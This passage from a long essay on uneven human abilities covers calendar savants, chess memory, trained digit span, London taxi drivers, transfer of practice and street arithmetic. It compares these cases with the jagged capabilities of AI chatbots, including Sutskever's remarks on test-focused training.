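RN already knew everything he needed to answer those questions. The 2010 calendar, for example, is identical to the 1982 one. The years he knew included all 14 possible calendars, but he apparently never noticed that they repeat. DG's knowledge ended just as sharply. When he was older, he got 94% right for 1985 to 2007, but only 27% for the six years before and 31% for the eleven years after. Other savants cover thousands of years, probably because they use the repetition.

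The two also understood calendars differently. Kennedy and Squire showed DG a single month for one second, without his knowing the answers beforehand, and he then answered 94% of questions about other dates in that year correctly. RN looked for 10 to 30 seconds and got 35% right. They also told each of them the weekdays of two dates in an unnamed year and asked for the weekday of a third. DG got 78 out of 79 right, while RN did no better than chance. A test that asked only for the weekdays of familiar dates would have missed this difference.

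*The savant syndrome* claims that savant skills always go with "massive memory", but that memory may be quite narrow. DG learned lists of dates and times better than three people his age, but learned sentences and numbers less well than they did. RN, however, did better than his three comparison participants on all four tasks. Heavey and colleagues also cite research in which savants remembered words no better than other people did.

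### Obsession and practice

Practice matters. When Kennedy and Squire began testing DG, he did not know the calendar for 1993. His score for that year rose from 37% to 96% between two sessions two and a half weeks apart. His father later told them that DG had lost interest in calendars and was memorizing American highway maps and the weather in various cities.

Hughes and colleagues tested how quickly other people could learn the skill. They spent about 35 minutes teaching 58 adults the rules for 2015 only. By the end, adults without autism answered about 77% of questions correctly. Autistic people with other savant skills did about as well, at 74%, but took longer. On the harder questions they needed nearly 18 seconds, compared with 12 for the other groups.

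This shows that calendar rules are easy to learn, but the task was much easier than what savants do. A single year uses only one of the 14 calendars, whereas the savants in Heavey's study usually answered questions about dates from across a century within five seconds. Hughes and colleagues suggest that their savants were slow because they checked their answers carefully. They may also have found the questions harder.

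Francesca Happé and Pedro Vital proposed that autistic people who are less interested in other people's minds have more time and attention for other things, which could explain why some practise a skill for years. Julia Simner and her colleagues instead proposed that savants feel an obsessive need to rehearse. Hughes and colleagues compared the two ideas by giving questionnaires to 44 autistic adults with savant skills, 36 autistic adults without them, and 31 adults who were not autistic. The savants did not report worse social skills than the other autistic people, which counts against Happé and Vital's idea. They did score higher on one of four kinds of obsessive behaviour, which includes taking a long time to get things "just right".

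The savants also reported more sensitivity to sounds, lights and other sensations, a stronger drive to analyse systems, and more technical and spatial ability. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because participants reported their own savant skills and nobody tested them. People who rate themselves highly on one question may do so on others. The technical questionnaire asked about fascination with numbers, and 16 of the 44 savants had named maths as their skill, so some of the difference was almost guaranteed. Participants also had to fill in long questionnaires alone, which excludes many people like those in Hill's institutions.

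### Noticing details and patterns

Other researchers think savants begin with an unusual way of perceiving. Simon Baron-Cohen and his colleagues suggest that sharp senses make some autistic people attend closely to details, which helps them notice rules such as those in the calendar. In Mottron's theory of veridical mapping, autistic people are good at detecting how one system corresponds to another, such as how musical pitches match note names or how dates match weekdays.

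Hughes and colleagues found that savants learned calendar calculation no more accurately than other participants, and they treat this as evidence against veridical mapping. But they told participants the rules, so the test would not show whether savants are especially good at discovering them. They also found no clear difference in attention to detail between savants and other autistic people, though their data were too weak to rule one out.

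Allan Snyder, an Australian scientist, argued that everyone's brain contains the raw information that savants use. He thought most people are aware only of the brain's interpretation of that information. They see a dog, for instance, but not the exact lines and shadows that make it look like one. He argued that ordinary people might gain savant skills if something weakened the brain areas that impose these interpretations.

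Snyder tried to produce this effect by using magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt part of the left side of the brain. In 2003, he and his colleagues tested 11 men, whose drawings did not improve consistently, although four of the men changed their style. In 2006, ten of 12 people became better at guessing how many dots were on a screen, and most of them got worse again as the effect wore off. Both studies were tiny, and a slightly better guess is still far from an exact count. Snyder's theory also explains calendar calculation badly, because the weekdays of 1982 have to be learned and are not in anyone's brain as raw perception.

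Of these explanations, practice driven by intense interest has the best support, but it probably isn't enough alone. Cowan was unconvinced by it. He followed two boys aged five and six who deliberately studied calendars, and found that they had already worked out some of the regularities. *Defining the clinical and cognitive phenotype of child savants with autism spectrum* (2017) reports that autistic children with savant skills had excellent working memory and were better at analysis than other autistic children. This suggests savant skills often build on strengths that are also useful for other things.

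IQ seems to matter less. Hughes and colleagues cite a study in which autistic savants did not differ from other autistic people in standard intelligence. O'Connor and Hermelin's eight savants showed no relation between speed and IQ, though eight people are too few to rule one out. The more able savants did use more of the calendar's rules. So one skill can far exceed a person's general level, but their other abilities may still limit how flexible it becomes.

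### Savant skills after brain injury

A few people seem to have gained savant skills from an injury or illness. One boy could repair and build mechanical things after a bullet damaged the left side of his brain when he was nine. An eight-year-old began to calculate dates after surgeons removed the left half of his brain. The neurologist Bruce Miller described 12 people with frontotemporal dementia who developed artistic or musical skills. The disease destroys the front and sides of the brain.

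Damage to the left side of the brain fits Snyder's theory, but strokes and injuries there are common and new talents are extremely rare. Doctors also publish the surprising cases and not the thousands of patients who gained no new talent. They seldom know how well the person could draw or play music before, because nobody had a reason to test it. Someone with dementia may lose other interests and spend all day painting. The damage might then have created a habit of painting, and that practice might have built the skill. These cases are good evidence that a skill can grow while other abilities decline, but poor evidence that the damage uncovered a skill already there.

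### Objections to the word "savant"

Joseph Straus, a music scholar who writes about disability, objects to treating savant syndrome as a medical condition that combines a tragic deficit with a superhuman gift. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report that he prefers to treat it as part of normal human variation, in which particular interests and skills can lead to extraordinary abilities. The label also encourages the stereotype that every autistic person has a hidden talent.

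Calendar calculation, the ability to name the weekday of a distant date, is a good example of Straus's point. *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* names two mathematicians, Professors Aitken and Conway, who could also do it. People admire this skill in a professor but may treat it as a symptom in a disabled man.

Hughes and colleagues argue instead that savants are a legitimate subgroup of autistic people. Their evidence is weak, because we would expect some average differences between people who do and don't report a talent even if talent were a matter of degree. A better reply to Straus is that researchers need a term for the contrast between a person's best skill and the rest. The contrast is real, and a talent can lead others to underestimate how much help someone needs. But researchers can describe a skill without diagnosing a syndrome, and the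 main American diagnostic manual doesn't list savant syndrome. "Savant skill" is therefore easier to defend than "savant syndrome", though "exceptional skill" would often do.

### How far AI systems resemble savants

Savants are exceptions to Karpathy's rule, because they can be brilliant at one thing and do badly at most others. But they are rare even among disabled people, whereas every leading chatbot is very uneven by human standards.

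Savants' peaks are also much narrower than a chatbot's. Intelligence tests do not measure the ability to calculate dates, and DG's ability did not extend to learning lists of numbers. GPT-5.4 scored highest on verbal ability and working memory, which people use for many tasks. A chatbot that can discuss law, medicine and programming in dozens of languages has a much broader ability than someone who knows the calendars for 47 years.

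Savants and chatbots also differ in their abilities outside the areas where they excel. Most savants can recognize their family, find their way around a house, pick up a cup and tell when someone is angry, even if some of them find social life difficult. They learned these abilities by living among people and objects, whereas chatbots learn about cups and anger mainly from text and pictures. Someone who looked only at test scores could overlook these everyday abilities in a savant with a low IQ score and wrongly assume that a chatbot with a high exam score has them.

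Calendars, arithmetic and much of music follow strict rules, and a learner can quickly find out whether an answer is right. According to Karpathy, AI companies make the fastest progress on tasks with these two features. The reasons differ, because DG studied calendars for pleasure and a company chooses what to reward. But in both cases, clear feedback may help determine which skills can grow far beyond the rest.

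The other similarity is that a skill can end abruptly. RN's failure on 2010 resembles that of a model that solves a sum but gets it wrong when an irrelevant detail is added. Both can have the knowledge a task requires and not apply it when the task looks unfamiliar. RN's limit was easier to predict, though, because once Kennedy and Squire knew which years he had learned, they could tell fairly well which questions he would get wrong.

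## Expertise: how long practice builds a narrow peak

Many savants may perceive unusually from the start, so it is hard to tell how much of their skill comes from practice. Chess players, taxi drivers and people who train at one task in a laboratory provide better evidence, because most have ordinary abilities outside their specialty and researchers tested some of them before they became experts.

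### What chess masters remember

In a thesis published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how strong and weak chess players think. Masters did not consider more moves than weaker players did. But after looking at a position for five seconds, they could put nearly all the pieces back in the right places.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated this with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. With positions of about 25 pieces from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon put the pieces on random squares, all three players did about equally badly, and worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

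The explanation is chunking, which means remembering several items as one unit. Most people can repeat "the cat sat on the mat", which has 17 letters, after hearing it once, but they can't do the same with 17 random letters. They already know the words in the sentence, so they only need to remember which ones they heard. A chess master similarly knows many common arrangements of pieces.

To find the chunks, Chase and Simon timed how quickly the players put pieces down. Pieces that a player placed within two seconds of each other were usually related, for example because one defended the other. Pieces separated by a longer pause were related only slightly more often than chance would predict. The master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces, compared with 2.6 for the amateur and 2.4 for the beginner. Over three quarters of the master's chunks fell into three familiar types, such as a chain of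 pawns.

He also remembered more chunks than the others, which Chase and Simon had not expected. They suggested that he might have worked out some of the position from his knowledge of where pieces usually stand. In a further test he recognized four of nine positions, but he was almost as accurate on the other five, placing 79% of the pieces correctly compared with 83%, so he was not simply recalling famous games.

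Three players is a small sample, but other researchers found the same effect in other fields. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) describes a study in which the most experienced programmers recalled 18 lines of a real program but only six of a scrambled one. In another study, people learned go and gomoku, two games that use the same board and stones. They then saw the same arrangement twice, rotated and with the colours swapped so that they would not recognise it. They remembered almost twice as much of whatever mattered in the game they thought they were looking at.

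Masters do have a small advantage on random boards, probably because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance. Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* describes a 1996 meta-analysis by Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon that found this advantage. Chase and Simon used too few random boards to detect a difference that small.

### From 7 digits to 80

Chess masters may have chosen chess because they were already good at remembering positions. Chase and the psychologist Anders Ericsson avoided this problem by training someone from scratch. *Skilled Memory* (1980) describes their subject, SF, an undergraduate whose memory and intelligence were average for a student. A researcher read him random digits at one per second, and he repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he got them all right and one digit shorter if he didn't.

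SF began with a normal span of seven digits. According to Ericsson et al., his span had reached 79 after more than 230 hours of practice, and he later managed 82.

On the fourth day SF said he had reached his limit. On the fifth his span jumped above ten digits, because he had begun to turn the digits into running times. He was a very good long-distance runner, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he used ages for groups that could not be running times, so 896 became a man aged 89.6.

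SF needed more than running times to remember so many digits. He arranged his groups of three or four digits into larger groups, and those into still larger ones, so that he knew where each belonged. Another trainee, who turned digits into dates and times of day, never got past about 18 digits because she tried to keep all her groups in short-term memory.

Chase and Ericsson tested whether his skill depended on reading digits as running times. His span fell by about 20% when they gave him digits that he could not read this way, and rose by more than 25% when he could read all of them this way.

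SF's span for random consonants was still about seven after this practice. A second runner learned SF's method and reached 68 digits, but his span for letters did not grow either. Both men had learned to store digits in long-term memory, and their short-term memory had not grown.

Someone like SF would get full marks on the digit questions in an intelligence test, and a psychologist might wrongly conclude that he had an outstanding working memory.

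A few hundred hours of this kind of practice at one task could also make a typical person more uneven than most people ever are. If someone with a typical jaggedness index (J) of 0.70 on ten tests practiced until one average score reached the limit of +3, their J would become about 1.14. In the Swiss study of healthy adults, only 6.2% had a J above 1. The trained person would still be much less uneven than GPT-5.4, whose J was about 2.7.

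SF was unusual in some ways. He knew a great deal about running, and he kept practicing for two years, while another participant lost interest after a couple of weeks. But his early progress was much like that of two students in a 1929 experiment, who reached 14 digits after about 50 hours.

### What London taxi drivers gain and lose

To get a full licence, London taxi drivers have to learn "the Knowledge", which covers roughly 25,000 streets and thousands of landmarks. *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory* (Woollett and Maguire, 2009) compared 20 drivers with 20 other men on a long series of tests. The groups did not differ significantly in IQ, attention, working memory or planning. The drivers were better at recognizing London landmarks and judging which of two landmarks was closer to a third.

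The drivers were worse at learning some new things. In one test, participants studied 16 photographs on a board and then tried to put them back in the same places. The drivers needed more attempts to place them all correctly, and remembered fewer of the places half an hour later. They also did worse at remembering pairs of words and at redrawing a complicated figure from memory.

The published statistics imply that the drivers were about 1.35 standard deviations worse than the comparison group at learning the places, and about 1.14 better at judging distances between landmarks. We can't conclude from this that the drivers lost more than they gained. Woollett and Maguire chose landmark questions that ordinary people could answer, because a test of 25,000 streets would have been impossible for the comparison group.

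People with this pattern of abilities might be more likely to become taxi drivers. Woollett and Maguire (2011) checked this in *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes* by testing 79 trainees at the start of their training and retesting most of them three to four years later. At the start, those who later qualified did not differ significantly in IQ, memory or brain structure from those who failed or from 31 men who were not training. The successful trainees studied for about 35 hours a week, or roughly 5,800 hours in total, while those who failed studied for about 17 hours a week.

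By the end, the men who had qualified were better than the comparison group at judging distances between landmarks, but worse at redrawing a figure from memory after half an hour. The back of their hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, had also grown. The trainees who failed showed no such growth, although they too had improved on the landmark test.

Driving itself is unlikely to be why the back of the hippocampus is larger in taxi drivers. According to *Does hippocampal volume explain performance differences on hippocampal-dependant tasks?*, it is also larger in them than in London bus drivers, who drive for as long but on fixed routes, and than in doctors, who have to learn a great deal that is not about places.

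The evidence that intense practice weakens other abilities is not as strong as the evidence that it improves the practised one. The 2011 study found only one memory test on which the qualified men did worse, and their scores may partly reflect who stayed in training. But the same weakness had appeared in earlier groups of drivers, and an earlier study suggests that it fades after they retire. If the effect is real, intense practice can slightly weaken a related ability while strengthening the practised one.

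### Whether practice carries over to other abilities

Psychologists distinguish near transfer, in which training helps with similar tasks, from far transfer, in which it helps with very different ones. Near transfer is common. For example, expert mental calculators usually have digit spans two or three times longer than normal, because they have to keep numbers in mind as they work. Schools that teach chess to improve children's maths are hoping for far transfer.

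Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet have combined many studies of far transfer. In *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?* (2016), they found that children who had chess lessons scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than other children on school subjects and mental tests. But almost none of the studies gave the other children a new activity too, so the chess groups may have tried harder because they enjoyed doing something new or because their teachers expected them to improve.

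Sala and Gobet's later results were less encouraging. *When the Music's Over* (2017) put the average benefit of music lessons at only 0.16 standard deviations, and better-designed studies tended to find less. In *Working Memory Training in Typically Developing Children* (2017), training improved performance on other memory tasks by nearly half a standard deviation but improved other abilities by only about 0.12. They concluded that far transfer rarely if ever happens.

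Some researchers think this is too pessimistic. In *Near and Far Transfer* (2022), Emmanuel Bigand and Barbara Tillmann reanalysed Sala and Gobet's data on music and argued that music lessons have a small benefit. In *Improving Fluid Intelligence with Training on Working Memory* (2015), Jacky Au, Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues combined 20 studies of a difficult memory exercise and found a gain of 0.24 standard deviations on reasoning tests, or between three and four IQ points.

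Even if the optimists are right, these gains are tiny compared with SF's improvement in remembering digits. People might also score better on a reasoning test by learning a trick that works only on such tests, just as a digit test would have given the wrong idea of SF's memory. The evidence therefore favours the prediction, from Goldfeder and colleagues' view, that practice mostly improves the skill people practise.

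General ability still helps people acquire a skill. *The Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) reports an average correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and reasoning ability. At that correlation, people 3 standard deviations above average in chess would be about 0.7 standard deviations above average in reasoning. So a chess master probably reasons better than most people, but by much less than their chess skill suggests.

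The correlation was 0.32 among young players and only 0.11 among adults. Ability may matter most while people are learning, before differences in practice build up. Or less able players may give up, so the adults who still play differ less in ability.

### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever used human practice to explain why AI models do much better on tests than at real work. In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why a model that wins programming contests isn't a better programmer in general. Sutskever compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solving every problem and memorizing every technique, with one who practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Both men thought the second student would have the better career.

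Sutskever said that models are "much more like the first student, but even more". Developers collect every contest problem they can find, make variations of them, and train the model on them all. He suspects that developers also choose training tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to pass. Patel joked that this makes the researchers the ones gaming the tests.

The comparison is really about what a test score reveals. Suppose a contest score is simply the sum of a student's general programming ability and what they gained from practising contest problems:

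$$\text{score} = \text{ability} + \text{gain from practice}$$

If two students both score 90 in programming, and practice added 50 points for one and 10 for the other, their underlying abilities are 40 and 80. Practicing for 10,000 hours doesn't make a student a worse programmer, but it does make the score a worse guide to everything else the student can do.

Sutskever's comparison works well on this point. Psychologists could learn almost nothing about SF's memory for letters from his digit span, and a model's contest score may similarly be a poor guide to how it will handle a company's untidy software. The Yale Review reports that GPT-4 did extremely well on programming questions published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones, which suggests that its training data included some of the earlier questions. Chase and Simon's chess master, by contrast, did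 about as well on positions he did not recognize, because he had learned patterns that occur in many games. A high score can therefore come from memorized answers, narrow practice or general ability, and only testing with new kinds of question can show which.

Heavy practice can explain why a model's best scores are so high, but not why it sometimes fails at things that almost every adult can do. Human experts keep the ordinary competence they had before they specialized. A student who spent 10,000 hours on contest problems would still know that he has to take his car to the repair shop. Practice raised SF's digit span without lowering his letter span, and the taxi drivers had normal attention and reasoning.

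Models also fail within the subject that developers trained them on most. Sutskever gives the example of a model that fixes a bug by introducing another, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. He was describing the models of late 2025, and newer ones may do this less often. Chess masters make mistakes too, but it would be very strange for a master to keep correcting and repeating the same blunder.

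A chatbot has also practised far more subjects than Sutskever's student, because pre-training, the first stage of its training, uses text about nearly everything. Patel suggested that pre-training is like getting 10,000 hours of practice in each subject without having to train on each one separately. Sutskever did not think it has a human equivalent. He pointed out that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply.

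He therefore also needs to claim that models generalize much worse than people do, and the example of the two students cannot establish that. A student who does very well after 100 hours was probably more talented to begin with, so the example mixes the effects of practice with those of ability. Researchers could separate them by training copies of one model on different numbers of contest problems and comparing the copies on ordinary programming. If the extra training raised only contest scores, the model would resemble SF. If it made the model worse at ordinary programming, the model would be more like the taxi drivers, whose memory for new things seems to have suffered as they learned the streets.

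## Street mathematics and unschooled reasoning: skill tied to its setting

SF's training with digits did not improve his memory for letters, which are a different kind of material. But in the early 1980s, psychologists in Recife, Brazil, found children who were excellent at arithmetic in one place and poor at the same arithmetic in another.

Nunes, Carraher and Schliemann (1985), in *Mathematics in the streets and in schools*, studied five young street vendors with an average age of 11. The researchers went to them as customers, bought unusual quantities and asked for the total and the change. Later they gave the children the same sums as school exercises. The children solved about 98% of the sums correctly at the stall, 74% as word problems and 37% as bare sums on paper.

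An earlier study in Liberia compared schooled and unschooled adults, so its results could have come from other differences between the two groups. In Recife, the same children succeeded at problems in the street and failed at school exercises. The sample of five was very small, but the children did the school exercises second, so any benefit from practice should have raised those scores.

### Two ways to subtract

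Suppose a customer buys goods for 135 cruzeiros and pays with 200. Carraher and Schliemann, in *Revisiting Mathematics In and Out of School*, explain that a vendor might take away 100, then 30, then 5:

$$200 \to 100 \to 70 \to 65$$

At school, children write 135 under 200 and start from the right. They cannot take 5 from 0, and there are no tens to borrow, so they borrow from the hundreds. The 2 becomes 1, the first 0 becomes 9 and the last 0 becomes 10. They then work out 10 − 5, 9 − 3 and 1 − 1, which gives 65.

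A child who half remembers this method might subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column. That gives 135, so the customer would get back as much as the goods cost. A vendor would probably notice that 135 and 135 come to far more than 200. A child working on paper is dealing with single digits and may never think about the total.

Vendors also chose steps that suited the numbers. To subtract 58 from 253, a vendor might take away 53 to reach 200, and then take away the remaining 5 to reach 195. Round numbers like 200 are easy to remember because they have no tens or units to keep track of.

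Carraher and Schliemann later decided that street and school methods depend on the same properties of numbers, though they were at first tempted to call the street methods a "different mathematics". Both methods break a number into parts and deal with the parts separately, and both rely on this leaving the total unchanged. So the vendors understood subtraction, and their trouble was mostly with the school's way of writing it down.

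### Shoppers and dairy workers

Some adults also do arithmetic better while shopping or working than on tests. The anthropologist Jean Lave (1985), in *Introduction: Situationally Specific Practice*, describes Californian shoppers who correctly calculated which of two products was better value 98% of the time in the supermarket, but averaged 59% on a test with comparable problems. Workers who filled orders at a dairy in Baltimore made no errors while researchers watched them, but averaged 64% on a test. These workers had about six years of schooling, and their job required arithmetic that American schools teach two or three years later.

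On the tests, people tried to use the methods they had learned at school, even when they couldn't remember them well. At work they used whatever units were convenient. The dairy workers calculated with the prices of whole cases, and tailors in Liberia measured cloth in "trousers' worth", a unit of one and a quarter yards.

Lave also mentions a teacher, James Herndon, who discovered that one of his weakest pupils had a paid job keeping score for a bowling team of eight. Herndon wrote some bowling problems for his class, and the boy couldn't solve them.

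The test was more demanding than the supermarket, though. According to Lave, shoppers began to calculate only when they could already see roughly what form the answer would take, usually after narrowing the choice to two products. A shopper who faces an awkward comparison can choose by taste instead, while a test-taker can't swap a hard question for an easier one. Shoppers also often made mistakes at first and then corrected them, which is easier with the products in front of them.

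### Market children in Kolkata and Delhi

In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (2025), Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the Recife experiment on a much larger scale in India. In Kolkata they tested 201 children who worked in markets. A researcher posing as a customer might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, then pay with a 200-rupee note. The child had to work out the two prices, 16 and 21 rupees, add them to get 37, and give 163 in change.

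In each of three such sales, 95 to 98% of the children were right by their second try, and most used no paper. But only 54% passed a written test of two-digit subtraction, and only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit. The children did no better when the researchers asked similar questions aloud, so reading was not the main obstacle.

In Delhi, Banerjee and colleagues tested 400 working children. They also asked 200 schoolchildren of similar age, almost none of whom had ever handled a sale, to run a pretend shop with plastic goods and money. The table shows how many in each group answered correctly.

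| | Working children | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Three sales (real or pretend) | 96–99% | 51–69% |
| Five imagined sales, on average | 76% | 96% |
| Written subtraction | 51% | 76% |
| Written division | 15% | 56% |

The schoolchildren did surprisingly well on the imagined sales, which were word problems about selling things. They needed the paper and unlimited time they were given. The average child wrote down about 100 numbers over the whole session, and some worked out 24 × 8 by adding up eight 24s. The children also had paper in the pretend shop but did much worse there, perhaps because the game was strange or exciting, an explanation Banerjee and colleagues accept they cannot rule out.

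They then made the pretend shop more like a real one by setting a time limit and taking away the paper. Only 10% of a new group of 271 schoolchildren gave the right change. The researchers also tried a word problem about a situation that should have been familiar to everyone. A boy takes 200 rupees to a market where peas cost 100 rupees a kilogram and tomatoes cost 90. He buys 450 grams of peas and 200 grams of tomatoes. How much money does he have left? He spends 45 rupees on peas and 18 on tomatoes, so the answer is 137. Without paper, 36% of the working children got this right on the first try, compared with 1% of the schoolchildren.

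In tests of several other explanations, offering the Delhi children money for correct answers made no difference, and encouraging them or starting with market problems to put them at ease did not help them with subtraction. Banerjee and colleagues think working children do badly on school sums because such sums prompt them to use school methods they never mastered. The children's use of paper fits this explanation. Only 4% used it to price a single item they sold, but 58% used it for a sum with no story.

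### Doubts about the street studies

Some of the gap between performance at the market stall and on the written test comes from how researchers measured it. Market traders in India often round prices, so Banerjee and colleagues accepted rounded answers at the stall. For an exact total of 35.5 rupees, they counted any answer from 30 to 40 as correct if it was a normal way of rounding. They did not accept rounded answers on the written test. Selling also requires multiplication, addition and subtraction but seldom long division, so subtraction is a fairer comparison than division.

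The figure of about 97% also reflects selection, because the children were already trusted with sales. A shopkeeper is unlikely to let a child who keeps making mistakes handle the money. But these children were not unusually good at school arithmetic. In Delhi, 15% of them could do the written division, compared with 18% of the city's children in an earlier survey.

Putting a sum into a story may also matter less than it appeared to in Recife, where children scored 74% on word problems and 37% on bare sums. Banerjee and colleagues gave working children in India spoken addition and multiplication problems, using the same numbers with and without a story. The children got 72% right with a story and 64% without. Schoolchildren did slightly worse with the story. The Indian figures come from far more children and are probably the better guide. If so, most of the difference between stall and classroom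 comes from the methods and operations each requires, and only a little from whether the numbers refer to real goods.

In *School mathematics and its everyday other*, Greiffenhagen and Sharrock (2008) re-examine four of Lave's case studies and question whether they show two different kinds of mathematics. They credit such research with correcting an oversimplified picture of how people reason, but think some of the accounts offered in its place just reverse it. Carraher and Schliemann would partly agree. They report that some readers of their work dismissed street arithmetic while others wanted schools to teach it, and they reject both reactions.

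Street methods have limits because vendors learn only what selling requires. A vendor who works out the price of three items at 50 cruzeiros each by adding 50 three times may never learn that 50 items at 3 cruzeiros each cost the same. A vendor who doesn't know this can't price the 50 items by adding 50 three times, and adding 3 fifty times is slow.

Some skill carries over between street and school. According to *Candy Selling and Math Learning*, by the psychologist Geoffrey Saxe, children who both sell sweets and go to school use their street methods on school problems and a few school methods when selling. In Delhi, working children who were still at school did almost twice as well on abstract sums as those who had left, but no better on the problem about peas and tomatoes.

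### White bears in Central Asia

Researchers have found a similar puzzle in logic. In the early 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria travelled to villages and nomad camps in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia, where the government was replacing traditional farms with collective ones. He explains in *The Making of Mind* that he hoped to see whether this rapid social change altered how people think.

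He gave people syllogisms, in which two statements lead to a conclusion. In one, he told them that all bears are white where there is always snow and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya, a group of Arctic islands, then asked what colour the bears there were. Language Log's *One question, two answers, three interpretations* reproduces an exchange in which a villager replied that he had seen only black bears and said, "I do not talk of what I have not seen". The villager added that he might believe an old man who had been there and seen a white one.

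Luria concluded that people without schooling had difficulty reasoning from statements alone, while people who worked on collective farms did better. When he asked villagers to repeat syllogisms, they often changed them. Rozenberg Quarterly describes one syllogism that begins by stating that precious metals do not rust. Some people without schooling repeated this as "precious metals rust", or turned it into a question. Some failures to draw the right conclusion may therefore have come from misremembering the statements and had little to do with logic.

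But one villager, Nazir-Said, repeated a syllogism perfectly and still didn't give the expected answer. Luria told him that there are no camels in Germany and that the city of B. is in Germany, then asked whether B. has camels. Nazir-Said said that a large city should have them. When Luria pressed him, he explained that Kazakhs or Kirghiz would live there. As Language Log points out, this is good reasoning from different premises. If every large city has Kazakhs or Kirghiz, and they always keep camels, B. must have camels.

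The discussion also suggests that villagers may have suspected a trick. Strangers from Moscow were asking odd questions while the state was taking over people's farms, and it was safest for villagers to talk only about what they had seen. Members of collective farms may have done better because they were more willing to cooperate. But Luria's team did try to put people at ease by talking with them at length in tea houses and presenting the questions as riddles.

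### Refusing the premises

The American psychologist Sylvia Scribner, who also led the dairy research, studied syllogisms in West Africa in the 1970s. She asked people to explain their answers and found the explanations more revealing than the scores. In one problem, everyone who owns a house pays house tax, Boima doesn't pay it, and the question is whether he owns a house. Someone who answers that Boima may own a house but be too poor to pay has rejected the first statement because it doesn't match what they know about taxes. When people based their explanations on the statements, they nearly always reached the right conclusion, whether or not they had been to school.

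Scribner called the habit of answering from experience an "empirical bias". On her account, schools teach children to accept a problem's statements for the sake of argument. For example, a pupil told that a train leaves at 3 o'clock learns to use that time without asking whether the train runs on schedule.

If she is right, people should reason better when experience can't help them. Hawkins, Pea and colleagues (1984), in *Merds That Laugh Don't Like Mushrooms*, found signs of deductive reasoning in children aged four and five, using problems that included imaginary creatures such as merds. Children have no experience of merds, so they have little choice but to accept what the tester says about them. Dias, Roazzi and colleagues (2005), in *Logical reasoning and fantasy contexts*, gave make-believe problems to five-year-olds in England and Brazil, and the differences between schooled and unschooled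 children disappeared.

The best test used adults like those Luria studied. In *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises*, Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris compared illiterate adults who had never been to school with adults who had a little schooling. With minimal instructions, both groups answered from experience. When the researchers suggested imagining that the unfamiliar statements described a distant planet, both groups could reason from them. The suggestion gave no clue to the answer and taught no logic, so the adults must already have been able to make the inference.

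### Literacy or schooling

Most people learn to read at school, so Luria's comparisons could not separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling. Scribner and Michael Cole separated them by studying the Vai people of Liberia (*The Psychology of Literacy*, 1981). The Vai have their own script, which adults teach one another at home and use mainly for letters and records. Some also learn to read Arabic by studying the Qur'an, and some learn English at government schools.

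People who could read only Vai did no better on syllogisms than people who couldn't read at all, which is evidence against the idea that literacy itself makes people reason abstractly. English-language schooling improved scores and, especially, people's explanations of their answers. Literacy in the Vai script had narrower benefits that matched how people used it. For example, regular letter writers were better at explaining a board game to someone who couldn't see it.

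Scribner and Cole could not test the effect of schooling without literacy, because hardly anyone gets much schooling without learning to read. Schooled people may also have differed from their neighbours in other ways, such as having lived in a city. But the study is strong evidence that reading alone does not change how people reason in general.

### Missing ability, unfamiliar task or different procedure

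Someone who fails one form of a task may lack the ability, misunderstand what the tester wants, or be using a different procedure from the one that works for them elsewhere. A misunderstanding should clear up once the tester explains the task or makes it familiar. Someone using the wrong procedure will need practice with a better one, and someone who lacks the ability will fail every form of the task until they are taught.

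Misunderstanding fits the syllogism results best, because one sentence about a distant planet was enough to change people's answers. It fits the arithmetic results less well, because the Delhi schoolchildren were used to word problems and knew what the tester wanted. Their only procedure depended on paper and time. Without paper, almost none of them could work out how much money the boy had left, and even with a hint to break the problem into steps and round the numbers, only 5% got the answer.

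Some children who failed a test probably did lack the ability, rather than having a skill that the test missed. Only 3% of the Kolkata market children could solve a spoken division problem. Selling gives them little practice at division, so there is no reason to think that most could do it elsewhere.

### What a tester can conclude

The Delhi results show how misleading a single test can be. Of every 100 working children, 49 failed the written subtraction test, but only four got the first sale wrong, allowing for rounding and a second try. At least 45 of those 49 had therefore just calculated a price and the change correctly. A teacher who concluded from the written test that the 49 could not subtract would have been wrong about roughly nine in ten of them.

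A good score can be just as misleading. Only about half of the same children passed the written test, though someone who had watched them at work might have expected nearly all of them to pass. So a tester checking for a general skill needs to try several forms of the task, including some the person has never practised.

These findings are a problem for Mitchell's claim that people's skill at one thing can often predict their skill at similar things, since selling vegetables and doing sums on paper seem very similar. They are less of a problem for Karpathy, because a difference in average scores doesn't affect how strongly two abilities correlate. The people who calculate best at the market might also do best on paper. But most of the correlations between human abilities come from formal tests, and scores on those tests may correlate partly because they all depend on experience of taking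 tests. Scores from stalls, kitchens and workshops might correlate less strongly.

The same caution applies when a chatbot advises someone who needs a car repaired to walk to the repair shop. Before deciding that the chatbot doesn't know the car has to be there, a tester should rephrase the question or first ask what the mechanic will need. If the chatbot then gets it right without having been given the answer, it had the knowledge and failed to use it. That finding is useful to its developers, but the person who asked in the ordinary way still got bad advice.

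## Animals with narrow abilities that exceed ours

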